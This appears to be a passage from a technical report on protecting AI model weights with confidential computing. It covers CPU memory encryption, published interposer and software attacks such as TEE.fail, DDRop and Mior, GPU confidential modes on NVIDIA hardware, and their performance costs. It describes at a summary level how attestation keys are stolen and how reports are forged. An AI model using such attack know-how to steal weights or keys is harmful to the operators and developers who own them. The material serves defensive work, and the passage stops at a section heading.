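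A server can also have encrypted memory without TDX or SEV-SNP. Intel (2022) warns that its general memory encryption does not protect against a malicious operating system or hypervisor. AMD's basic version uses a single key for the whole machine, so any software with access to the memory gets plaintext. Both help against someone who steals a memory module, but an operator worried about the hypervisor needs to confirm that TDX or SEV-SNP is on.

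### What a memory capture now contains

| Access | Capture from a confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|
| An account or administrator rights inside the virtual machine | Plaintext, within the limits of those rights |
| Control of the hypervisor, including snapshots | Ciphertext with SEV-SNP; TDX refuses access |
| A device with DMA | Access refused, except to memory shared with the host |
| Cold booting, or removing the memory modules | Ciphertext |
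| Crash dumps and swap that the virtual machine writes to disk | Plaintext, unless the operator encrypts the disk |

A cloud administrator who pauses a confidential virtual machine under SEV-SNP can still get a complete, consistent image of its memory, but the image is encrypted. Wilke (2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers behind the BadRAM attack, notes that TDX blocks host software from both reading and writing the encrypted data, while SEV-SNP blocks only writing. AMD's current processors have an option called ciphertext hiding that blocks reads too. The virtual machine's owner can require it at launch, and the attestation report shows whether it is on.

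Some memory has to stay readable to the host because most devices cannot use the virtual machine's key. The virtual machine exchanges data with these devices through shared, unencrypted pages. An encrypted weights file can pass through these pages safely, but once the virtual machine decrypts the weights, it has to encrypt them again before sending them to the GPU this way. Newer processors can let an approved device access the virtual machine's private memory directly.

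None of this helps against compromised software inside the virtual machine. The memory controller chooses a key based on which virtual machine makes the request, regardless of which program is running. If an attacker takes over the serving program through a flaw in its handling of user requests, the processor decrypts the program's memory for them. A monitoring agent with administrator rights can also read plaintext. Attestation doesn't prevent this because, as Asad and colleagues put it, it proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct.

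Separate accounts, Yama and kernel lockdown matter as much inside a confidential virtual machine as on any other server. If an operator moves a large collection of logging tools, debuggers and remote-management software into one, anyone who can control those tools has access, even though the cloud provider does not. Running less software is safer and makes attestation more meaningful, since someone has to decide whether the attested code deserves trust.

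### The same data gives the same ciphertext

TDX and recent versions of SEV-SNP encrypt memory with AES, the standard cipher, in a mode called XTS. (AMD's earlier SEV-SNP processors use a close relative called XEX.) Intel notes that XTS is more typically used for storage devices. The hardware encrypts each 16-byte block separately:

C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext and C is the ciphertext. E_K1 means encryption with AES under a first key, K1. ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is the tweak, made by encrypting the block's address under a second key, K2, with a further adjustment for the block's position.

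Because T depends on the address, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. If an attacker copies an encrypted block to another address, the processor decrypts it to garbage. But the encryption is deterministic. T does not change over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext.

A toy version with 4-bit blocks shows the effect. Suppose T is 0011 at address A and 1000 at address B, and the cipher turns 0101 into 1110, 1010 into 0001, and 1110 into 0100.

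| Write | Address | P | P ⊕ T | After the cipher | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0110 | 0101 | 1110 | 1101 |
| 2 | A | 1001 | 1010 | 0001 | 0010 |
| 3 | A | 0110 | 0101 | 1110 | 1101 |
| 4 | B | 0110 | 1110 | 0100 | 1100 |

Writes 1 and 3 produce the same ciphertext, so someone who sees only the last column can tell, without either key, that address A has gone back to an earlier value. Write 4 stores the same value at address B, but its ciphertext is different, so that observer can't link it to the other writes.

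This leak is most serious for data with few possible values. Model weights are probably a poor target because a loader typically writes them once, and each 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. The published attacks that exploit deterministic encryption targeted cryptographic keys instead. Such attacks could still expose an inference server's weights, since a thief who already has the encrypted weights file may need only a key to read it.

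### Integrity and freshness

Encryption keeps data secret but does not reveal tampering. If an attacker with access to the memory chips replaces the ciphertext at address A with 0111, the toy processor decrypts it to 1101 and keeps running, even though no program stored that value there.

Integrity protection detects changes like this. One common method stores each piece of data with a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that nobody can calculate without a key. The made-up ciphertext would have the wrong MAC, so the processor would reject it.

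A MAC alone doesn't stop an attacker from putting back old data. The attacker could save the ciphertext and MAC from write 1 and restore both after write 2. The old MAC still matches the old ciphertext, so the processor accepts them and reads 0110 when it should read 1001. Preventing this requires freshness protection, which tracks which version is the latest and keeps that record out of the attacker's reach.

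SEV-SNP protects integrity mainly by refusing unauthorised writes. As long as all writes go through the processor, a virtual machine should read either the value it last stored or an error. A device wired between the processor and the memory bypasses those checks. TDX has two modes (Intel, 2026). Logical integrity, the default, relies on similar access controls, while cryptographic integrity adds a cryptographic check. Neither TDX mode nor SEV-SNP guarantees freshness (that a read returns the last value stored) against someone who can interfere with the memory itself.

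Intel's earlier technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolates part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, had stronger protection on personal computers. Its encryption there changed with every write, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weaker encryption on servers to Intel's wish to raise that limit to 1 TB. A server for large models needs host memory on that scale, so it depends on the weaker design.

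### BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

BadRAM, published in 2024, showed that false information about a memory module's size could undermine SEV-SNP's integrity checks. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. An attacker could exploit it with physical access, control over firmware updates, or administrator-level access to a machine with a non-compliant memory module. AMD released new firmware that checks the memory when the server starts, and the attestation report shows whether it completed the check. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had confirmed that the fix worked.

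The next three attacks used an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Battering RAM, from the KU Leuven group that had worked on BadRAM, still worked after the vendors' fixes because its interposer behaved normally until the server was running. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected confidential computing on systems with DDR4 memory. WireTap also targeted DDR4 but only observed the traffic.

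TEE.fail extended this kind of observation to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys, which sign the reports that prove a machine is a genuine TEE, from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's newest processors with ciphertext hiding, which hides data from the hypervisor but not from someone tapping the memory.

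| Attack | Target | Access assumed | Finding | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation AMD EPYC processors | Physical access, or in some cases privileged software or control of firmware updates | An attacker could overwrite protected memory | AMD fixed it in firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Control of the host's software; an interposer costing under $50 | Recovery of secrets, and corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Out of scope; AMD planned no fix |
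| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access; equipment costing about $1,000 | An attestation key | Out of scope, according to Intel |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control of the host's software; an interposer costing under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel systems; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope for both; AMD planned no fix |

The prices are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. RAND's weakest class of attacker, the amateur, could afford $1,000 but would still have to control the server's host software, get into the building and attach a device to the right machine. TEE.fail could observe only one memory channel at a time, and it had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice.

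None of the four studies recovered model weights. The forged attestation reports are more worrying for an AI developer. With a stolen attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could make software running without any protection look like a genuine confidential virtual machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. A service that releases decryption keys based on such reports could give an attacker a model's key, and the attacker would not need to search memory for it.

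### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the physical attack closest to ordinary memory forensics. It uses an interposer that drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor keeps using old data. This directly exploits the missing freshness protection. The parts cost $159, excluding research and assembly, and the device runs at the memory's full speed.

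On a TDX server in the default mode, the team switched another customer's running virtual machine into debug mode, which let the hypervisor copy that machine's memory in plaintext. The team then restored the original data, and the machine kept running with its attestation unchanged. The copy would include a decryption key or plaintext weights if either was in host memory at the time. The case studies did not involve an AI model, so the team did not measure how much of a model an attacker would get.

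TDX's cryptographic integrity mode blocked this attack on another customer's machine but did not stop the team from forging the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, which let that machine pass as trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. An operator using TDX should still choose the stronger mode where it is available, because protecting a running server's memory is worthwhile even if attestation needs other safeguards.

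DDRop requires one brief visit to the server, after which the attacker can do everything else in software. Checking the hardware is therefore more useful than regularly checking who is in the building. An operator who inspects a server only on delivery would miss a device installed during a later repair.

Two other attacks from 2026 need no physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor leaves critical protections uninitialised when the server starts. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on an AMD server can recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in plaintext in the processor's caches. AMD assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-40671. Both attacks expose data, but only Mior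 also allows changes to memory and forged reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

For most companies that rent servers, Mior should be a more urgent concern than the interposers. Its attacker is a hostile hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is designed to keep out. A locked rack offers no protection against a provider's administrator working remotely. Companies that use SEV-SNP should read AMD's guidance on both attacks, ask their provider which firmware its servers run, and set their own attestation checks to reject older versions.

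### Should confidential computing cover physical attacks?

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that the interposer research did not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations and pointed to a table in its original technical paper.

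The vendors have a reasonable case. They published the limits of these features before the attacks appeared, and no processor can withstand every kind of physical tampering. Preventing tampering is normally the job of whoever runs the building. Memory encryption does stop simpler physical attacks, such as cold booting or stealing a memory module, which may explain why its scope confuses customers. In a white paper on TDX, Intel promises help against "many hardware-based attacks", and a buyer could easily assume that these include attacks with a $50 device.

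Researchers reply that customers pay for confidential computing partly to protect against physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that it is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. They note that access could come through a rogue technician or contractor, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels the provider to cooperate. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) also objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products should address.

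Chuang and colleagues add that many customers use the technology in ways the vendors never intended. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with their own server if it presents a valid attestation report. The server's owner then has the strongest reason to attack it, and can do so at home with no time limit.

The disagreement is about whether it makes sense to trust a company's technicians while distrusting its hypervisor. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as doing this, although the two usually belong to the same provider. The distinction is more reasonable than it sounds, because a large provider may have thousands of people and programs with some power over its hypervisors, many of them far from the server, but only a few people who can open the case. An interposer attack requires both kinds of access. Locking out the first group meaningfully reduces risk, but it doesn't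 protect against the provider as a whole.

How much protection remains depends on where the server is. A developer that owns and guards its own data centre can treat TDX or SEV-SNP as protection from remote intruders and its own administrators, and rely on physical security to stop attacks on the hardware. A developer that rents servers from a large provider has to trust that provider's guards, repair procedures and suppliers. If a developer installs a model on the premises of a customer who might want to copy it, encrypted host memory is a poor basis for protection, because the customer has the hardware and plenty of time.

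Vendors have begun to offer fixes for some attacks that they still formally exclude from their threat models. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes an attack that requires physical access and calls it out of scope, but still offers fixes, some released in December 2025. AMD is stricter about side channels. It told customers that the techniques in *TDXRay*, a study that traced memory access patterns in Intel's confidential virtual machines, were known and out of scope for SEV-SNP.

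A complete fix will probably require new processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

### Proving who runs the machine

In the meantime, vendors and independent researchers are trying to keep interposers away from trusted machines by showing who runs each machine. Ordinary attestation shows that a report came from a genuine processor, but not whether that processor is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench.

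Intel addresses this with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposes a standard format for these statements. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that ties attestation reports to the provider. AMD's key works only with SEV-SNP, and Intel's scheme covers only Intel processors.

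Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, works across vendors in three steps:

1. The organisation that runs the servers records the unique identifier of each processor and signs a certificate for it.
2. A remote party checks the server's attestation report in the usual way.
3. It then compares the identifier in the report or the vendor's certificates with the one in the organisation's certificate, and rejects the server if they differ.

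On a TDX server, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for the processor vendor. If an attacker extracts an attestation key from their own machine, the check should fail because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor.

Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. An ownership check therefore blocks a hobbyist with a server at home but not a dishonest technician in the data centre. To guard against the technician, the operator still needs physical controls, including having two people present for every repair and inspecting the memory slots before the server goes back into use.

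## Confidential computing on GPUs: what it protects and what it leaves out

TDX and SEV-SNP protect weights only while they are in host memory. To run the model, the GPU needs its own plaintext copy, and on an ordinary server a host administrator can read that copy. NVIDIA's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. In confidential mode, the GPU works as an extension of a confidential virtual machine. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange, and the host can no longer reach most of the GPU's memory, but the weights inside the GPU are still plaintext.

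The H100's confidential mode depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so it inherits that machine's weaknesses, including exposure to attacks such as TEE.fail.

### How the weights reach the GPU

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives NVIDIA's account of the process, and Gu and colleagues fill in much of the detail:

1. The host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU locks its memory until its firmware has wiped it, so nothing remains from the previous user.
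2. The GPU starts up, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agree on a master secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with a secret of its own. Both arrive at the same result, but someone who records the exchange can't work it out.
4. The virtual machine checks a signed attestation report from the GPU. If the report passes, the virtual machine's user marks the GPU as ready. The driver accepts no work before then.
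5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with a session key derived from the master secret. It writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer, which is in the unencrypted memory that it shares with the host and its devices.
6. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the protected region can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys that the GPU and the driver use on an H100, with separate keys for different kinds of traffic and, in most cases, for each direction.

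NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100 during manufacture and destroys all other copies. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation report. The report contains up to 64 measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates. It also sends a new random number with each request, and the GPU must include that number in its response, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.

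An operator can use NVIDIA's online service for these checks or run them locally. Nertney warns that a local verifier on an isolated network may have outdated information about revoked certificates. Either way, the operator trusts NVIDIA to have made the GPU properly and to publish correct reference values.

### Encryption on the link

The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, which avoids two weaknesses of the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP. AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of pseudo-random bits that it generates from the key and a number called the initialization vector (IV). The IV changes with every message, so the same data produces different ciphertext each time.

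Suppose the stream is 1011 for message 7 and 0010 for message 8, and the virtual machine sends the value 0110 in both:

- Message 7: 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101
- Message 8: 0110 ⊕ 0010 = 0100

Someone watching the link can't tell that the two messages contain the same value. Each message also has an authentication tag, which is a kind of MAC. The receiver chooses the IV from its own count of messages. If an attacker sends message 7 again, the receiver's count has already passed 7, so it uses a different IV, the tag doesn't match, and decryption fails. The link therefore has the freshness protection that encrypted host memory lacks.

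AES-GCM becomes unsafe if two messages use the same key and IV, so the software has to replace a key before its IVs run out. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the software could not yet replace keys automatically on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, the operator had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, and the application would crash if the IVs ran out. Operators who keep a server running for months should check whether their version still has this limit.

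### What the host can no longer reach

The host of an ordinary server can reach a GPU's memory and its control registers, which hold its settings and status. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks access to the protected memory and most of the registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million register locations from the host. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on.

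The purpose of most of those 1,042 locations isn't public. They may hold only harmless data, such as temperature readings, but outsiders can't confirm that, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the locations are for.

The H100 also restricts several less obvious routes:

- Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the machine remotely. In confidential mode, it can get only basic information about the GPU's health.
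- The GPU turns off JTAG, an interface that engineers use to debug chips.
- Once a processing unit in the GPU has used protected memory, the GPU stops it from accessing any memory outside the protected region. This makes it harder for a program to put plaintext where the host could read it.
- The GPU turns off its performance counters, which record how a program uses the hardware. They don't contain weights, but someone could use them to infer what the program is doing.

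Developers need performance counters to find out why programs are slow, so NVIDIA provides a separate developer mode that keeps both the counters and encryption on. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in this mode fails attestation. Operators should check that nobody has added an exception that accepts GPUs in this mode, since such exceptions are easy to add during testing and forget afterwards.

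The GPU destroys its session keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, and it has to wipe its memory before another customer can use it. The wipe addresses a problem that Zhou and colleagues demonstrated in 2016, when one virtual machine recovered pictures that another had left on a GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes modes in which each virtual machine gets whole GPUs to itself, which also prevents a neighbour from using the same GPU at the same time.

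The table shows what different people could read from an H100 in confidential mode if it works as NVIDIA describes:

| Access | What its holder can read |
|---|---|
| Control of the host or hypervisor | Ciphertext in the bounce buffer, and a few GPU registers |
| A device that records traffic on the PCIe link | Ciphertext |
| The next virtual machine to use the GPU | Wiped memory |
| Administrator rights inside the confidential virtual machine | Plaintext |
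| Ability to open the GPU package and probe it | Plaintext, if the probing succeeds |

The fourth row is probably the most important for an operator. The confidential virtual machine fully controls its GPU and holds the session keys, so Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has also defeated the GPU's protection.

### Plaintext inside the package

Nertney writes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM and that NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against "common physical attack tools, such as interposers". The processing units run "unencrypted code on unencrypted data", so calculation and GPU memory access are as fast as on an ordinary H100.

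Only access control therefore protects the weights in GPU memory, as Gu and colleagues point out in the 2025 version of their study. Under SEV-SNP, a confidential virtual machine's host memory is also encrypted, so a hypervisor that reads it gets ciphertext, whereas someone who got past the H100's firewall would get plaintext.

Encrypting HBM would not remove this risk completely. The hardware would still have to decrypt data for any request it classed as authorised, so a flaw that let an attacker pass as an authorised program would expose the weights. Encryption would help more against someone tapping the connections between the GPU chip and the memory stacks beside it.

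NVIDIA places that kind of attack out of scope, along with other "sophisticated physical attacks". This is reasonable for most operators, because HBM has no socket for an interposer and opening the package would probably destroy the chip. A terabyte of weights would fill thirteen H100s, so a thief would have to open thirteen packages without a serious mistake.

However, this is a judgement about difficulty, and neither NVIDIA nor Gu and colleagues report testing it. It is least reassuring for operators worried about the best-resourced states. The tamper protection in the draft SL5 standard is meant for those operators.

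NVIDIA claims protection against simpler physical attacks, and Nertney names interposers on the PCIe link and on DDR memory, the usual kind of host memory. The PCIe protection comes from the GPU's own encryption, but the DDR protection comes from the CPU, and TEE.fail has since shown that an interposer can defeat it. A buyer who reads only NVIDIA's list could easily miss that the DDR protection depends on another company's product.

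### An outside test of the H100

NVIDIA's documents describe what confidential mode is supposed to do. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined how much of this they could confirm, and presented their study at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference.

Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's software for that server could not yet give several GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, so they tested one GPU at a time. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record what it did, and identified six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU:

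| What the path carries | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents, but readable metadata that the host could also change |
| Small transfers of memory through the control processor | Encrypted contents, but the time taken hinted at the size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted contents; the host could see when a new report arrived |
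| Pages that move between host and GPU memory | Encrypted contents and commands, but some exposed signals from the channel that sets up the transfers |
| Commands to wipe GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs, including their data and model weights | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software for this path is closed |

Gu and colleagues conclude that recent changes protect most bulk data and commands, but that exposed metadata about the commands, such as their order and progress, could help someone infer what the GPU is doing. The host could also alter some of this metadata, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signatures and encryption should still stop the host from writing its own commands.

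Some of these leaks, such as transfer timing, are modest. The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference among the smaller ones. An observer could perhaps use timing to tell a large transfer from a small one, but not to learn anything about the values inside.

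None of the experiments recovered weights, so the exposed metadata is a minor problem for someone mainly worried about model theft. It may matter more to a service that promises to keep its users' activity private.

The last row of the table is more serious because it covers the path that carries the weights. The researchers saw the CUDA software request keys for the copy engines, which fits NVIDIA's description of encrypted transfers. They couldn't see how the software then handled the data, and they label their account of this path "reasoned speculation". The claim that an H100 encrypts weights on their way in therefore rests on NVIDIA's statements and some indirect evidence. It is probably true, since failing to encrypt bulk data would defeat the purpose of the product. But outside researchers can't yet verify it as thoroughly as they can verify the paths in NVIDIA's open driver.

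The firmware inside the GPU is also closed. NVIDIA's sources are inconsistent about which of two security processors switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues point out that both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU, so which one does this makes no difference to security, but the inconsistency shows how little outsiders can check.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper does not include a reply from the company, so it is unclear which findings NVIDIA accepts as flaws. They recommend encrypting the metadata as well as the contents, and either making transfers take the same time regardless of size or adding random delays. NVIDIA's newer drivers already have separate keys for the commands that wipe memory. One was still unused, and the researchers suspect NVIDIA may intend it for encrypting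 those commands.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

A test of one GPU doesn't cover the links between GPUs that a large model depends on. When a model is split across several GPUs, they constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Serving software may also use NVLink to copy weights between GPUs. If a server encrypts only the connection to the CPU, anyone who can tap NVLink can read this traffic.

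In a 2023 NVIDIA document, Nertney described H100s encrypting the data they send each other. But Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU mode that NVIDIA later released for Hopper, encrypts only traffic between the CPU and the GPUs and leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to concerns about speed. Protected PCIe also works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs, and all eight must be assigned to the same virtual machine.

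Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated hardware that encrypts and decrypts this traffic at close to full speed.

NVIDIA also described this feature before customers could use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper is from August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. A forum user later reported that eight B200s, a data-centre Blackwell model, were working together with encrypted NVLink after a driver update. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software now list support for one or several B200s. For operators, the release notes for the installed driver and firmware are a more reliable guide than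 a white paper, which may describe what the hardware will do eventually.

Blackwell can also replace the bounce buffer with inline encryption, in which the hardware encrypts the PCIe link directly and the GPU gets access to the virtual machine's private memory. The CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them and the software must all support this. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for inline encryption in February 2026.

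Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing from a single server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "encrypts every bus" across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including all NVLink connections. NVIDIA also says on a product page that confidential computing covers the full rack.

Encrypting a bus protects data only while it moves between components. The receiving GPU decrypts the data and may store it as plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the H100 does. So neither VentureBeat's description nor NVIDIA's is evidence that Vera Rubin encrypts HBM.

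According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips. The notes include no similar statement about the B200, which has HBM inside the package. This suggests that NVIDIA encrypts GPU memory where someone could tap it fairly easily, and otherwise relies on the package to protect it. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, an assessment should treat weights in HBM as plaintext on all three generations.

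| | Hopper | Blackwell with HBM | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer; inline encryption where all parts support it | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs protected together | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | Up to eight | 72 |
| HBM | Not encrypted | No published statement that it is encrypted | No published statement that it is encrypted |

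The limit of eight GPUs restricts the size of the models an operator can protect. Eight H100s together have 640 GB of memory, too little for the terabyte model from the earlier example. Eight Blackwell GPUs with 192 GB each have about 1.5 TB, which is enough for that model at 8 bits per weight but not at 16.

A larger model needs several servers, and the traffic between them needs separate protection. Many clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. The 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing, because it would give an untrusted device access to protected memory. The data must instead pass through the virtual machine, where software has to encrypt it before it leaves the server. Neither the GPU nor NVLink provides this encryption, so an operator who protects each server separately should also confirm that someone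 has configured it.

### Other accelerators

NVIDIA's approach to confidential computing isn't the only possible one. Gu and colleagues cite research on two other types of AI chip, the intelligence processing unit (IPU) and the neural processing unit (NPU), and note that researchers can generally modify the hardware of such chips more freely than that of a commercial GPU.

Earlier research on GPUs shows why this freedom is important. Graviton (2018) required changes to the part of the GPU that receives commands, but had to emulate them because NVIDIA's hardware is closed to modification. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but it didn't protect against physical attacks on that connection or on GPU memory. Other systems avoided hardware changes. Honeycomb, for example, analyses GPU programs before they run to check that they are safe.

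NVIDIA's accelerators may not all have the same protection. The Groq 3 LPX is an inference accelerator that works alongside Rubin GPUs and keeps data in fast on-chip memory (SRAM) instead of HBM. Its product page mentions confidential computing for the NVL72 rack but not for the Groq rack. If serving software puts some of a model's weights on a second kind of accelerator, their safety depends on that accelerator's protection.

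For any other accelerator, the H100 gives an operator a practical list of questions for the vendor:

- Can the accelerator prove its identity and firmware to a virtual machine before it receives any weights?
- Does it encrypt its links to the CPU and to other accelerators?
- Can the host, a management controller or a debugging interface still read its memory?
- Does it wipe that memory between customers?
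- Is its memory encrypted, and if not, is it inside the same package as the processor?

### The cost in speed

In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA measured how much confidential mode slows down a large language model on Blackwell. The test ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX and SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. At about 397 GB, the model is too big for one of the server's GPUs, so the results presumably include the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic.

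The 2026 tests used prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens, and 4 to 256 requests at once. The table gives the loss of throughput (tokens produced per second by each GPU) compared with the same setup with confidential computing off.

| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
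| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 4.9% for the short prompts and 2.8% for the long ones. The median time to produce each token after the first increased by between 0.9% and 8.1%.

NVIDIA summarises these results as "98%" of normal performance, which is slightly generous because only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less. In the worst case, an operator would need about 8% more GPUs to handle the same traffic (1 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 1.08). That is a real expense for a large provider, but small compared with the value of a frontier model.

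Most of the slowdown probably comes from sending work to the GPU, not from the calculations. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a task, confidential mode adds a short delay for encryption and checks. The delay hardly matters for a large task, but it adds up over many small ones. This would explain why the longer prompts usually slowed down less.

Software can therefore recover some of the speed by sending work in larger batches. NVIDIA describes changes to SGLang that group many small GPU operations together and copy finished tokens back without making the rest of the program wait. FlashInfer, a library that SGLang uses, times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest. The usual timers don't work in confidential mode, so FlashInfer's developers switched to a different clock on the GPU.

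The measurements included these recent changes, so an operator with older software may see a bigger loss. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, took the measurements using one model on one type of server. It says it also measured the delay before the first token, but its table of results leaves this out. Users notice that delay most when they send a long prompt, so an operator should measure it with its own model before promising customers a response time.

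Despite these gaps, lost speed is now a weak reason to leave confidential computing off. For a model that fits in one Blackwell server, the harder questions are whether the provider supports the right versions and whether the operator checks attestation properly. For the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native performance, and a buyer should ask for measurements as detailed as those for Blackwell.

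Loading a model is slower too. Nertney put the transfer rate between the CPU and an H100 in confidential mode at about 4 GB per second, limited by how fast the CPU can encrypt. At that rate, filling the GPU's 80 GB takes about 20 seconds. This delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but a provider that swaps models in and out of the same GPUs faces it each time it reloads weights from the CPU. Inline encryption on newer hardware should reduce the delay, since the CPU no longer has to encrypt the data in software and copy it through a bounce buffer.

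## Decryption keys: how they leak and how their release is controlled

Confidential computing protects weights while a server is using them, but the server first needs a key to decrypt them. Anyone with that key and a copy of the encrypted weights file can decrypt the model on their own computer, where none of the server's protections apply. A key can leak if someone finds it in a copy of memory or if a key-management service (KMS) releases it to the wrong recipient.

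### Why keys are recognisable in memory

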